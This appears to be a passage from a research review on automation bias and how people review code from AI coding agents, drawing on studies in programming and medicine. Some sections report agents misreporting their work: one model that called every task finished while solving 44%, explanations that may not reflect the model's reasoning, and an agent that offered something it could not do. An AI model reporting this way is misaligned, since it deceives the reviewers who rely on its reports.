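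Some new tools direct reviewers' attention on purpose. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, which picks out the few parts of a large change that most need human scrutiny and explains why. The researchers compared its selections with comments that human reviewers had made on past changes. This comparison can show whether Spotlight selects useful places to look, but researchers would need an experiment with people to measure what its users overlook elsewhere.

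Looking less closely at code that the AI hasn't commented on can be reasonable. Suppose a change has a probability p of containing a fault, and the AI finds a share a of such faults and raises no false alarms. If it reports nothing, the chance that the change still contains a fault is

p × (1 − a) / (1 − p × a)

If p is 5% and an AI reviewer that finds 42% of faults reports none, the chance of a fault falls to 3.0%. If the AI finds 72% of faults, the chance falls to 1.5%. At 1.5%, if a missed fault would lose 40 hours, a 15-minute (0.25-hour) check that finds half of the remaining faults prevents an average loss of 0.29 hours, so it is still just worth making under the checking rule. If the remaining faults are so subtle that the check finds only a third of them, it prevents an average loss of 0.19 hours and isn't worth the time.

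For the billing maintainer, both figures depend on the kind of fault. An AI reviewer with no record that the accountants have closed last year's invoices will almost never flag code that recalculates them, so the lack of a warning is little evidence that the code avoids that mistake.

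## Why do people who could catch a mistake let it through?

People who accept a coding agent's mistakes have usually checked its work in some way first. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people supervised a coding agent. Participants went beyond the compulsory automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but they still handed in faulty code in 43 of the 71.

| How the attempt failed | Tasks |
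|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one billing task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" might not reveal the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

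In 29 of the 43 failures, people never tested anything specific to the task. They rarely overlooked evidence that was in front of them. In 34 of the 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. These participants were not recruited as professionals and the code was new to them, but a maintainer could fail in the same way. A maintainer may know that the accountants have closed last year's invoices, but this helps only if the maintainer thinks to ask how the change affects those invoices.

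Researchers have several explanations for why people stop short of asking. The explanations overlap, and most of the good evidence comes from outside programming.

### Automation bias

Automation bias starts when the agent returns a finished change and the tests pass. The developer takes this as evidence that the whole change is correct, including the parts the tests don't cover, and sees no reason to look further. One of Dissanayake's participants said of the two sets of tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." All participants had been warned in the instructions that the compulsory checks covered only basic functionality.

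Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as when the billing maintainer approves the line that recalculates old invoices. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, the maintainer might forget that the monthly tax report also needs a currency column, which the agent never mentioned.

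The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems either because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The second reason seems less likely to apply to a maintainer who knows that the agent has no information about the accountants' rules. The report also says that the strength of this tendency appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

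Automation bias is well documented in aviation and medicine, but the evidence from programmers is thinner and partly contradictory. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) tracked the eyes of 21 programmers, who paid less visual attention to GitHub Copilot's code than to code people had written. Khojah and colleagues later found that reviewers spent longer on passages labelled as AI-written. Khojah's team varied only the label, while Al Madi compared different pieces of code, so Al Madi's result could partly reflect the code itself. Programmers may also have grown warier of AI-written code since 2022.

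### Anchoring on the first solution

Anchoring can mislead even a programmer who reads every line. They start from the first solution they see and adjust it until it looks acceptable, rather than working out what they would have done. If the billing maintainer had designed the currency change, they might have begun by deciding which invoices it could change. Instead, they see the agent's loop over every invoice and check whether it applies the right exchange rate. They could correctly confirm the rate and still approve a loop that changes invoices it shouldn't.

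Researchers often measure the pull of advice by how far it moves a person's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring it, and 1 means adopting it completely.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this measure to experts. Twenty-eight people who worked in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was a real one, very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

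*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same experiment, fitted an equation that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so the two counted almost equally.

Giving independent advice about half the weight is often sensible, and the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. But it is worrying that they still moved toward the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own initial estimate.

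The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence on the experts. They never repeated the task without AI, and estimates of this kind vary a good deal. Their second estimates would sometimes have been closer to the AI's figure even if they had ignored it, because they and the AI were estimating the same true percentage.

This method is hard to apply to programmers because they rarely have a first answer of their own to move away from. In the review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people who started from an AI review commented on a narrower set of lines, but anchoring is only one possible explanation. The case for anchoring in code review therefore rests mostly on evidence from other settings.

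### Quick progress over slow reading

A developer who has little trust in the agent can also skip reading its code. Running the program gives a result in seconds, while reading the code takes effort now to avoid a fault that might not have appeared for months. The billing maintainer opens the payment page, sees prices in euros and moves on to the next request.

Määttä and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers tended to avoid trying to understand code when their priority was to finish the task. Some teams do this knowingly. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one participant who builds software engineering agents described the approach by saying, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." The study calls the result comprehension debt, meaning that code goes into use before anyone can explain it or change it safely.

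This preference could be a bias towards immediate rewards, but it could also be a response to who pays for mistakes. Under the checking rule, a check is worth making if the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose the developer expects to bear only a share s of that loss, and accountants, support staff and customers bear the rest. The check is then worth the developer's own time only when

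s × p × d × L > c

In the earlier example, a 15-minute check prevented an average loss of one hour. The check saves the company time on average, but it saves the developer time only if s, the developer's share of the loss, is more than 25%. A rational developer who expects to bear a tenth of the loss would skip it.

Employers can make programmers more or less likely to check AI output. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Meta's performance metrics for engineers include the number of lines of code generated by AI, which rewards output whether or not anyone reads it. Holding programmers accountable for the code encourages them to check it. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported going through AI output line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and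 found the work harder as a result.

People who get code quickly don't always skip reading it. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), an experiment on creativity in programming, 11 of the 16 participants who had AI write their solution then examined the code by hand to check its quality and whether it followed the approach they had in mind. People with AI finished the earlier stages sooner, which left them more time for checking. Outside an experiment, they might have spent that time on the next task.

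### The missing mental model

Programmers also learn by writing code, and they may miss this learning if they only approve it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs. Naur wrote that a team with this theory keeps control over every modification. When the team breaks up, the program "dies", even if it keeps running and giving useful results. This becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

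On this account, programmers have to make decisions when they write a function, and they remember some of the reasons. When they later review a change to that function, they have expectations that the change can violate. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that even someone who writes messy code builds a partial mental model of it, while someone who accepts the same code from an AI may not.

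The billing maintainer starts with eight years of such knowledge. Suppose agents write most of the changes over the following year, and the maintainer tries each one out but reads few of them. One change makes the system retry failed payments, with a safeguard against charging anyone twice. Months later, an agent removes the safeguard while tidying up the code. Anyone who had written the safeguard would object at once, but the maintainer, though still the company's expert on billing, doesn't know why it was there.

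This can happen to a programmer whose general skill hasn't declined. As a result, a task that was once within their expertise can fall outside it without them changing jobs, or perhaps even noticing.

The evidence so far is mostly testimony. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) examined practitioners' discussions and found accounts of developers who couldn't explain code they had merged. The study points out that this lack of understanding can go unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, and that code review reveals it only if reviewers ask about the reasoning. Willison describes trying out a feature, guessing how it works and then glancing over the code. This is often sufficient, but if the core of an application becomes a black box, he writes, "we can no longer confidently reason about it." *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment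 on how well developers understand code they produced with AI, and notes that such studies remain rare.

There are reasonable objections to Naur's view. Programmers have always worked with code they only partly understood, including old systems, other people's libraries and answers copied from the web. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and argues that the theory of a program now has to be kept mainly in the code, because coding agents retain nothing between sessions and because knowledge written as code can be run and checked, unlike knowledge in someone's head.

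This is good advice for the closed invoices. A test that fails whenever a closed invoice changes would catch the agent's mistake whether or not anyone remembered the rule. But someone has to know the rule to write the test, and even a good set of tests will miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

### Workload and time pressure

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, so each change gets less time. Checking code with an AI's help may also be more tiring than it feels. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased people's workload when they were trying to understand Java code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The study attributes this to the extra work of managing the exchange with the AI and comparing its output with their own understanding of the program, while still having to understand the code. People who knew Java better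 read more efficiently without AI, but the study found no sign that this made the extra work lighter.

A tired or hurried reviewer can save effort by relying on whatever is easiest to see, such as a green tick beside the tests. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment admitted being "more mindless" in a rush, when finishing mattered more than quality.

The pathology experiment tested time pressure directly, by giving people ten seconds per image for half of the images.

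| With AI support | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (regression coefficient) | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Hurried experts didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. With only 19 cases in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown, and that some earlier studies found people relied less on automation when time was short.

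For programmers, the evidence linking time spent to catching mistakes is only correlational. Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after they found it, and the experiment didn't randomly assign people more or less time. Typing and mouse activity did little to predict who would resolve the defect. People who resolved it spent a larger share of the task not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking.

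### Counting biases in programming sessions

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) counted such biases among programmers in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They watched seven students and seven professionals work for an hour each on projects of their own choice, thinking aloud and using whichever AI assistants they liked. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as running the code or writing a prompt, and judged that 983 (48.8%) involved at least one cognitive bias.

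Their categories came from a list of 239 biases, taken from earlier research and Wikipedia. With a cognitive psychologist, they kept the 90 that seemed relevant and sorted them into 15 groups. Two groups were the most common when people were using AI:

- *Instant gratification* means preferring whatever gives an immediate result, even if it will cause errors later. The researchers saw it in 156 AI-related actions, by 13 of the 14 people. One participant pasted in styling code for a web page, unsure whether it would work. It overwrote the existing styles and broke the page.
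- *Suggester preference* means favouring a suggestion because it comes from an automated or more systematic source, without evidence that it is better. It includes automation bias, and appeared in 102 AI-related actions by 10 people. One professional who didn't want to deal with HTML, the language of web pages, asked ChatGPT for a version in Python and pasted it in unread. When that failed, he did the same with another assistant until he had something that ran without errors, seven minutes later.

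The paper's headline figure, 56.4%, is the proportion of AI-related actions that were biased, according to its results. The abstract misstates it as the proportion of biased actions that involved AI.

| | Judged biased | All actions | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions involving AI | 456 | 808 | 56.4% |
| Other actions | 527 | 1,205 | 43.7% |
| Total | 983 | 2,013 | 48.8% |

AI-related actions were biased more often than other actions (56.4% versus 43.7%), although they made up less than half of all biased actions (456 of 983, or 46.4%). Zhou and colleagues report that the difference in rates is highly significant, but their test treats all 2,013 actions as independent. The actions came from only 14 people, each with their own habits, so the test understates the uncertainty.

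Observers also may not be able to recognise a bias reliably. A bias is a fault in how someone reached a decision, and the observers saw mainly the decision. The professional who pasted in code unread may have trusted ChatGPT too much, wanted a quick result or taken a sensible risk. When code is easy to undo, trying it is often the fastest way to find out whether it works, and seven minutes is a short time to get a working page in a language the programmer would rather avoid.

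The categories make this worse because they cover opposite choices. Accepting the AI's suggestion too readily counts as "suggester preference", and rejecting it in favour of one's own code may count as "self-preference". Thanking a chatbot counts as "humanization". With enough categories, observers can find a bias behind almost any action, and 40% of the biased actions had more than one bias.

The coders discussed each case until they agreed, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often they had agreed beforehand. Their eventual agreement is therefore weak evidence that another team would have made the same judgements. In the study by Dissanayake's team, two coders working separately on a simpler task, classifying the messages that participants sent to the agent, gave the same answer 75% of the time.

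People later undid or discarded 29.8% of the AI-related actions labeled biased and, by subtraction, about 29.0% of those without the label, so the label barely predicted whether an action would be reversed. That doesn't settle whether the biased actions turned out worse, because people don't reverse mistakes they haven't noticed. Researchers were also judging about half of all actions biased before AI assistants. On an older set of ten categories, 47.1% of the actions in these sessions counted as biased, compared with 45.7% in an earlier study of programmers working without AI.

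The sessions provide well-observed examples of professionals pasting in code without reading it, on their own projects and with researchers watching. They don't establish how often this leads to programmers accepting a fault, or which mechanism is responsible.

### Does expertise protect?

The evidence from medicine is better controlled, because researchers can give specialists wrong advice about cases with known answers. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

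| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. But even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every reading in both columns, so the figures don't show how they would have done alone.

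A smaller experiment is more encouraging. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked harmless features as aneurysms. With these false alarms, the share of cases rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

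Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the most experienced readers could be partly luck. The difference between the tasks may also matter. A reader checking a marked blood vessel has one specific thing to confirm or dismiss, while a reader rating a mammogram has to place the whole image on a scale where neighbouring categories can both seem defensible. If that explains the difference in results, expertise protects best against mistakes that are specific and easy to inspect.

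The pathologists fell in between. They were grouped into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and each step up was associated with 0.06 less reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most experienced group would therefore have relied on it about 0.18 less than the least experienced, and average reliance was around 0.5. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues note that the resistance that comes with experience can also lead an expert to reject good advice.

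The study's headline rate of automation bias, about 7%, isn't comparable with the radiologists' much higher figures because it measures something different. It is 38 cases out of all 560 AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, rather than the share of wrong suggestions that experts followed. On the question that mattered clinically, whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the sample, experts changed their answer to match the AI's in only 67 cases. They corrected an error in 29 of these and introduced one in the other 38.

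A programmer can approve a change without opening it, whereas a radiologist has to look at the image to do the job. Good agents also make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 on routine work, which gives programmers less reason to be on guard. However, a programmer can run the code to test a suspicion, and a maintainer has knowledge of the project that the agent lacks. The percentages from medicine therefore can't substitute for the missing figures on programmers, but experience probably weakens the effect of wrong advice in programming too, without reliably removing it.

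The coding experiment fits that pattern, since even the advanced programmers missed many of the silent defects. People who often handed multi-step tasks to an AI agent were not detectably better at catching its mistakes than people who seldom did.

Participants' confidence didn't help predict whether they had caught the defect either, but those who felt they had checked more thoroughly than usual were more likely to have caught it. Among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they resolved. Experts may therefore learn more by asking themselves whether they checked as well as they normally would than by asking whether they are sure.

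### What the assistant contributes

Reviewers miss some mistakes partly because AI-written code looks tidy whether or not its logic is right. In a colleague's code, careless naming or a muddled layout can suggest that the thinking was careless too. Reviewers who rely on such hints get fewer of them from AI code, where a function that mistakenly recalculates closed invoices may well be the neatest in the file. Al Madi found in 2022 that Copilot's code was already about as readable as human programmers' code.

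Confident explanations could have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. The closest evidence for programmers is Kaufman and Murali's experiment, in which plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit to people judging AI-written assertions.

An explanation can also be wrong about the system that produced it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on AI explanations in general, argues that explanations produced after the fact are designed to win users' trust and often don't reflect what the model computed. If an agent explains that it converted the old invoices "for consistency", that may sound reasonable but not be the cause. The maintainer can only use it as a claim to check against the code.

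Agents also write the pull request descriptions, which reviewers read first and may read instead of the code. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Only OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists. Its pull requests also had the highest merge rate, at 82.6%, and the shortest median time from opening to completion, at 0.02 hours. GitHub Copilot's had a merge rate of 43.0% and took a median of 13 hours.

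Just over a minute is hardly enough time to read a description, let alone the code. But the clear layout may not be the reason for the speed. Codex's changes were also smaller, and some developers may have read them before opening the pull request. Codex was the only one of the five agents to use a structured style, so the effect of the style can't be separated from the effects of Codex's other characteristics. Watanabe and colleagues make no causal claim, and they didn't examine whether the descriptions matched the code.

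An error in a description can spread. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent links a small change to an unrelated issue and the developer approves the link without checking. Other AI tools then summarise the change based on the wrong issue and assign it to a reviewer with the wrong expertise. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to doubt several documents that agree with one another.

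Agents also report whether they have finished the job. How much a report of success is worth depends mainly on how often the agent makes the same report when it has failed. Let q be the share of tasks that the agent gets right, and suppose it always reports success on those. Let b be the share of its failures that it also reports as successes. The chance that a reported success is real is then

q / (q + (1 − q) × b)

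Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a set of trials in which one model submitted its work as finished every time, although it had solved only 44% of the tasks. The chance that a given submission was sound was therefore 44%, the same as before the model submitted it. If the model had held back four out of five failures while still submitting every success, the chance would have risen to about 80%. A developer can't tell from the wording of a report which kind of agent wrote it, and has to learn that from how the agent's earlier reports turned out.

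A description can mislead an expert even when everything in it is true. Suppose the agent summarises the billing change as "Adds a choice of currency and updates existing records to match. All tests pass." The maintainer knows that closed invoices must not change, but the summary doesn't mention invoices. Their eight years of experience would be enough to recognise the mistake if they read the code, but they have little reason to object to the summary.

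## How much review does AI-written code get, and do more faults get through?

Public records from open-source projects show who commented on an agent's pull request, whether the project merged it, and whether someone fixed it later, but they are less reliable evidence of who read the code. People take part in reviewing agents' pull requests about as often as they review other people's in the same projects, but they comment less on the code itself. It is harder to establish whether the software is worse as a result, because most studies of faults in AI-written code did not examine human review.

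### Who reviews agents' pull requests

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, the dataset that Yu and colleagues used to study habituation. About 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. A person visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of all the pull requests.

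Most of the difference disappeared when Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, which suggests that most of it does not come from neglect of AI-written code in particular.

| Same projects only | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI agents reviewed it | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people reviewed it | 5.7% | 16.5% |
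| Both reviewed it | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The low overall figure comes mainly from the other projects, for which the dataset has no human-written pull requests for comparison. By subtraction, about 74% of agents' pull requests in those projects had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 10%. Those projects may review all pull requests lightly, whoever wrote them.

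Within the shared projects, people's comments differed more between agent-written and human-written pull requests than their participation did. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues call this steering and count it separately from review. Excluding steering and commands to other automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one.

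That gap is probably overstated. A reviewer who finds a fault in the code and tells the agent to fix it has reviewed the code, but the comment may count as steering instead. A comment that says only "done" or "thanks" counts as review. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

### Why a silent approval proves little

Duma and colleagues classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not tell which ones someone had read. They acknowledge that reviewers may have approved some of these without writing anything.

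People may read agents' code more or less often than the 16% suggests. Suppose the billing maintainer asks an agent for the currency change, reads all twelve files in an editor, and has the agent correct two of them before opening a pull request. With nothing left to comment on, the maintainer merges it a minute later. The public record would look the same if the maintainer had never opened a file. The record can also overstate review, because a person can write "looks good to me" under code they haven't read.

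Researchers also have to decide who counts as a reviewer. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

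For tasks in a programmer's own field, it isn't obvious whether the person who invoked the agent or a colleague should review the code. The person who invoked the agent didn't write the code and may know the system best, so their review can be both fresh and well informed. But they also chose the task and approved the plan, and may want to be finished. A colleague would be more independent but might never have heard of the accountants' rule about closed invoices.

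The AIDev figures are also somewhat old. *3100 Opinions* reports that by early 2026, projects were merging far fewer of agents' pull requests without human review. However, Yu's team found that repeat reviewers grew more approving over time.

### Longer conversations about AI-written code

A finding by Zhong and colleagues seems to point the other way. They compared 6,519 conversations that people had started about agent-written code with 116,874 about human-written code, and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion when reviewing the AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding alongside Duma's results.

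Each conversation is a thread of comments attached to particular lines. Threads on human-written code had 1.76 comments on average, so an 11.8% increase brings the average to about 1.97. That is about one extra comment for every five threads.

The agents' own replies count towards the total. In two-thirds of the threads on agent-written code, the agent joined in and the conversation continued past the reviewer's first round. In one 16-turn thread, the agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The reviewer wrote that they wished it had mentioned this before offering. Much of the thread was about what the agent could do, with very little about the code.

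A pull request with no comments on specific lines has no threads, so it doesn't appear in Zhong's data. Both findings can therefore be true, since people may comment on agents' code less often but have longer exchanges when they do.

The content of the first comment may matter more than the length of the thread. Questions about the code's purpose or design made up 31% of people's first comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers may have learned that agents answer such questions poorly. A question of this kind, such as "Why does this touch old invoices?", would have exposed the billing mistake.

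### Who pays for the review

Writing a change takes little effort with an agent, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they make that decision. Respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if the contributor had kept it small, explained why the project needed it, tested it beyond the automatic checks and answered questions, and if someone would maintain the code after it was merged.

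When these things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt". They distinguish it from incorrectness, since a correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains it, while an unfinished one can be easy to review if the author is open about what is uncertain. An agent's polished description doesn't necessarily help, because it may leave out why the change is right for this project.

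A contributor who sends in unread code saves their own time but takes up the reviewer's, much like the developer in the earlier example who bears only a tenth of the loss from a fault. Reviewers can respond by reading less carefully or by refusing the contribution. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Afroz and colleagues, who studied 294 open-source repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been.

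*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that projects merged 76.8% of agents' closed pull requests, compared with 82.8% of human-written ones. This suggests that reviewers don't approve everything agents submit, but it doesn't show that they rejected the faulty pull requests. Some of the difference could be under-reliance, with reviewers rejecting good code from agents.

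The survey asked people what they would do in hypothetical situations, so it is better evidence of reviewers' standards than of how they behave when busy.

### Does merged AI code need more fixing?

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked whether merged pull requests later needed fixes. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI agents' changes as for people's. If 10% of human-written changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agents' changes would. The researchers identified possible fixes, then checked each one using human annotators and an AI judge. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

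About 70% of the verified fixes came from the same agent that had written the original change. Such repairs may take little effort, but someone still has to notice the fault first.

A later fix means that a fault got into the project, but not necessarily that a reviewer over-relied on the agent. There may have been no reviewer, or the fault may have been one that nobody could reasonably have caught. Some reviewers also knowingly merge a change with a small problem and plan to fix it the next day. Agents could make this more common, since a follow-up fix now takes little effort.

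Developers who use AI can also open more bug fixes because they are producing more work overall, even if their code has no more faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers whose AI-labelled pull request was merged were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. (This happened after 45.5% of pull requests in general.) They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which an earlier fault shouldn't cause. After accounting for this general increase in output, there was no clear excess of fixes.

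The company data linked a change to a fix only by author, repository and date, so the two might have been unrelated. *Who Finishes the Job?* verified each link, so it is better evidence that agents' changes needed more repair. It would still be useful to apply the same check on feature requests there.

Projects revert a change, undoing it completely, when it causes serious trouble or is no longer wanted. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, projects reverted 11.5% of human-written changes within 90 days and 10.5% of Claude Code's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If other agents are similar, their changes may need more small repairs than human-written ones without being more likely to fail completely.

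*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automatic analyser to check Python projects before and after merging 1,210 bug fixes written by agents. Most of the new problems were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The study concludes that merging is not a reliable sign of quality, but it had no human comparison, so it can't show that agents' fixes were worse than people's. Agents that changed more code introduced more problems, and the differences between agents largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for the size of the changes.

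### Handing AI-assisted code to another developer

The best controlled evidence on what happens to the code afterwards comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application called RecipeFinder, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions without AI.

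The median time for AI users in the first phase was 30.7% shorter. For habitual AI users, the estimated saving was over half. But Borg and colleagues let people work how they preferred, so this comparison could partly reflect differences between those who like using AI and those who don't.

The second phase was properly randomised. A coin flip, in effect, decided whether a developer inherited AI-assisted code.

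| Second phase | Inherited AI-assisted code (40 people) | Inherited other code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth of the result, from 1 to 10 (mean) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Code covered by tests (median) | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is an automatic score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, that deducts points for patterns that make code hard to follow. None of the four differences was statistically significant. A separate Bayesian analysis found that code scored only about 0.10 points higher when a habitual AI user had written the original with AI.

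The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. About half of the participants across both phases took breaks, so the researchers often had to replace the recorded time with the person's own estimate.

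Even so, the result is mildly reassuring, because a strong effect should have shown up here if AI-assisted code were routinely too messy for anyone but its author to work with.

The study by Borg and colleagues is much less informative about over-reliance, because it kept only solutions that passed a set of acceptance tests. If a developer accepted a fault, either the tests caught it and the solution dropped out of the analysis, or the tests missed it and nobody counted it. The agent's loop over every billing invoice might be very easy for the next developer to extend, but it would still change invoices that it shouldn't.

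The handover also tested a different kind of understanding from the one that worried Naur, because the second developer was always new to the code. The first developers didn't return to explain or change what they had written, so the experiment can't show whether working with AI had left them with a weaker mental model of it.

Four participants with AI each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The largest solution had 10,788 new lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. It had one of the best CodeHealth scores in the first phase, but whoever works on the code next still has more to read.

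The experiment took place mainly in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and the original application had only about 2,500 lines. Borg and colleagues describe less reassuring results from larger projects, in a study of 806 GitHub projects by He and colleagues. Development sped up after projects adopted the Cursor editor, but automatic analysers also gave more warnings and the code became more complex.

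### Bugs in generated code are not bugs that reviewers missed

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, December 2025) found that bugs were widespread. Its updated version covers 126 studies up to June 2026. The most commonly reported problems were functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and "stability bugs", which include crashes, slowness and code that is hard to maintain.

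Most of these studies examined code before any developer had a chance to reject it, so they don't show whether developers are letting bad code through, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of that. Half of the studies used existing public datasets such as HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions and automatic tests check the results, without anyone deciding whether to accept the code. Researchers inspected code by hand in 28% of the studies, but they did so to find bugs rather than to decide whether to accept it.

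Suppose an assistant writes 100 functions and 30 are wrong. One developer accepts 3 of the faulty functions and another accepts all 30, so their over-reliance rates are 10% and 100%. A study of the generated code would report 30 bugs in both cases.

The survey also doesn't show how often today's models make mistakes. It counts the kinds of bug that studies reported, not how often a typical developer encounters them. It includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, and some of its examples come from GPT-3.5 and the original Codex model.

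Gao and colleagues report a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers in which most respondents said that bugs in AI-written code were easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they work. The hard ones came from misunderstood requirements, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases. If this is right, most faults that reach a finished product will be of the hard kind, like the recalculated invoices, even if the assistant makes many more of the easy kind.

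### Accepting insecure suggestions

Some early experiments tested whether people accepted bad suggestions, usually by asking them to write code that had to be secure. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Most of the 47 participants were students, so the result mainly applies to people who lack the knowledge to judge the assistant's suggestions.

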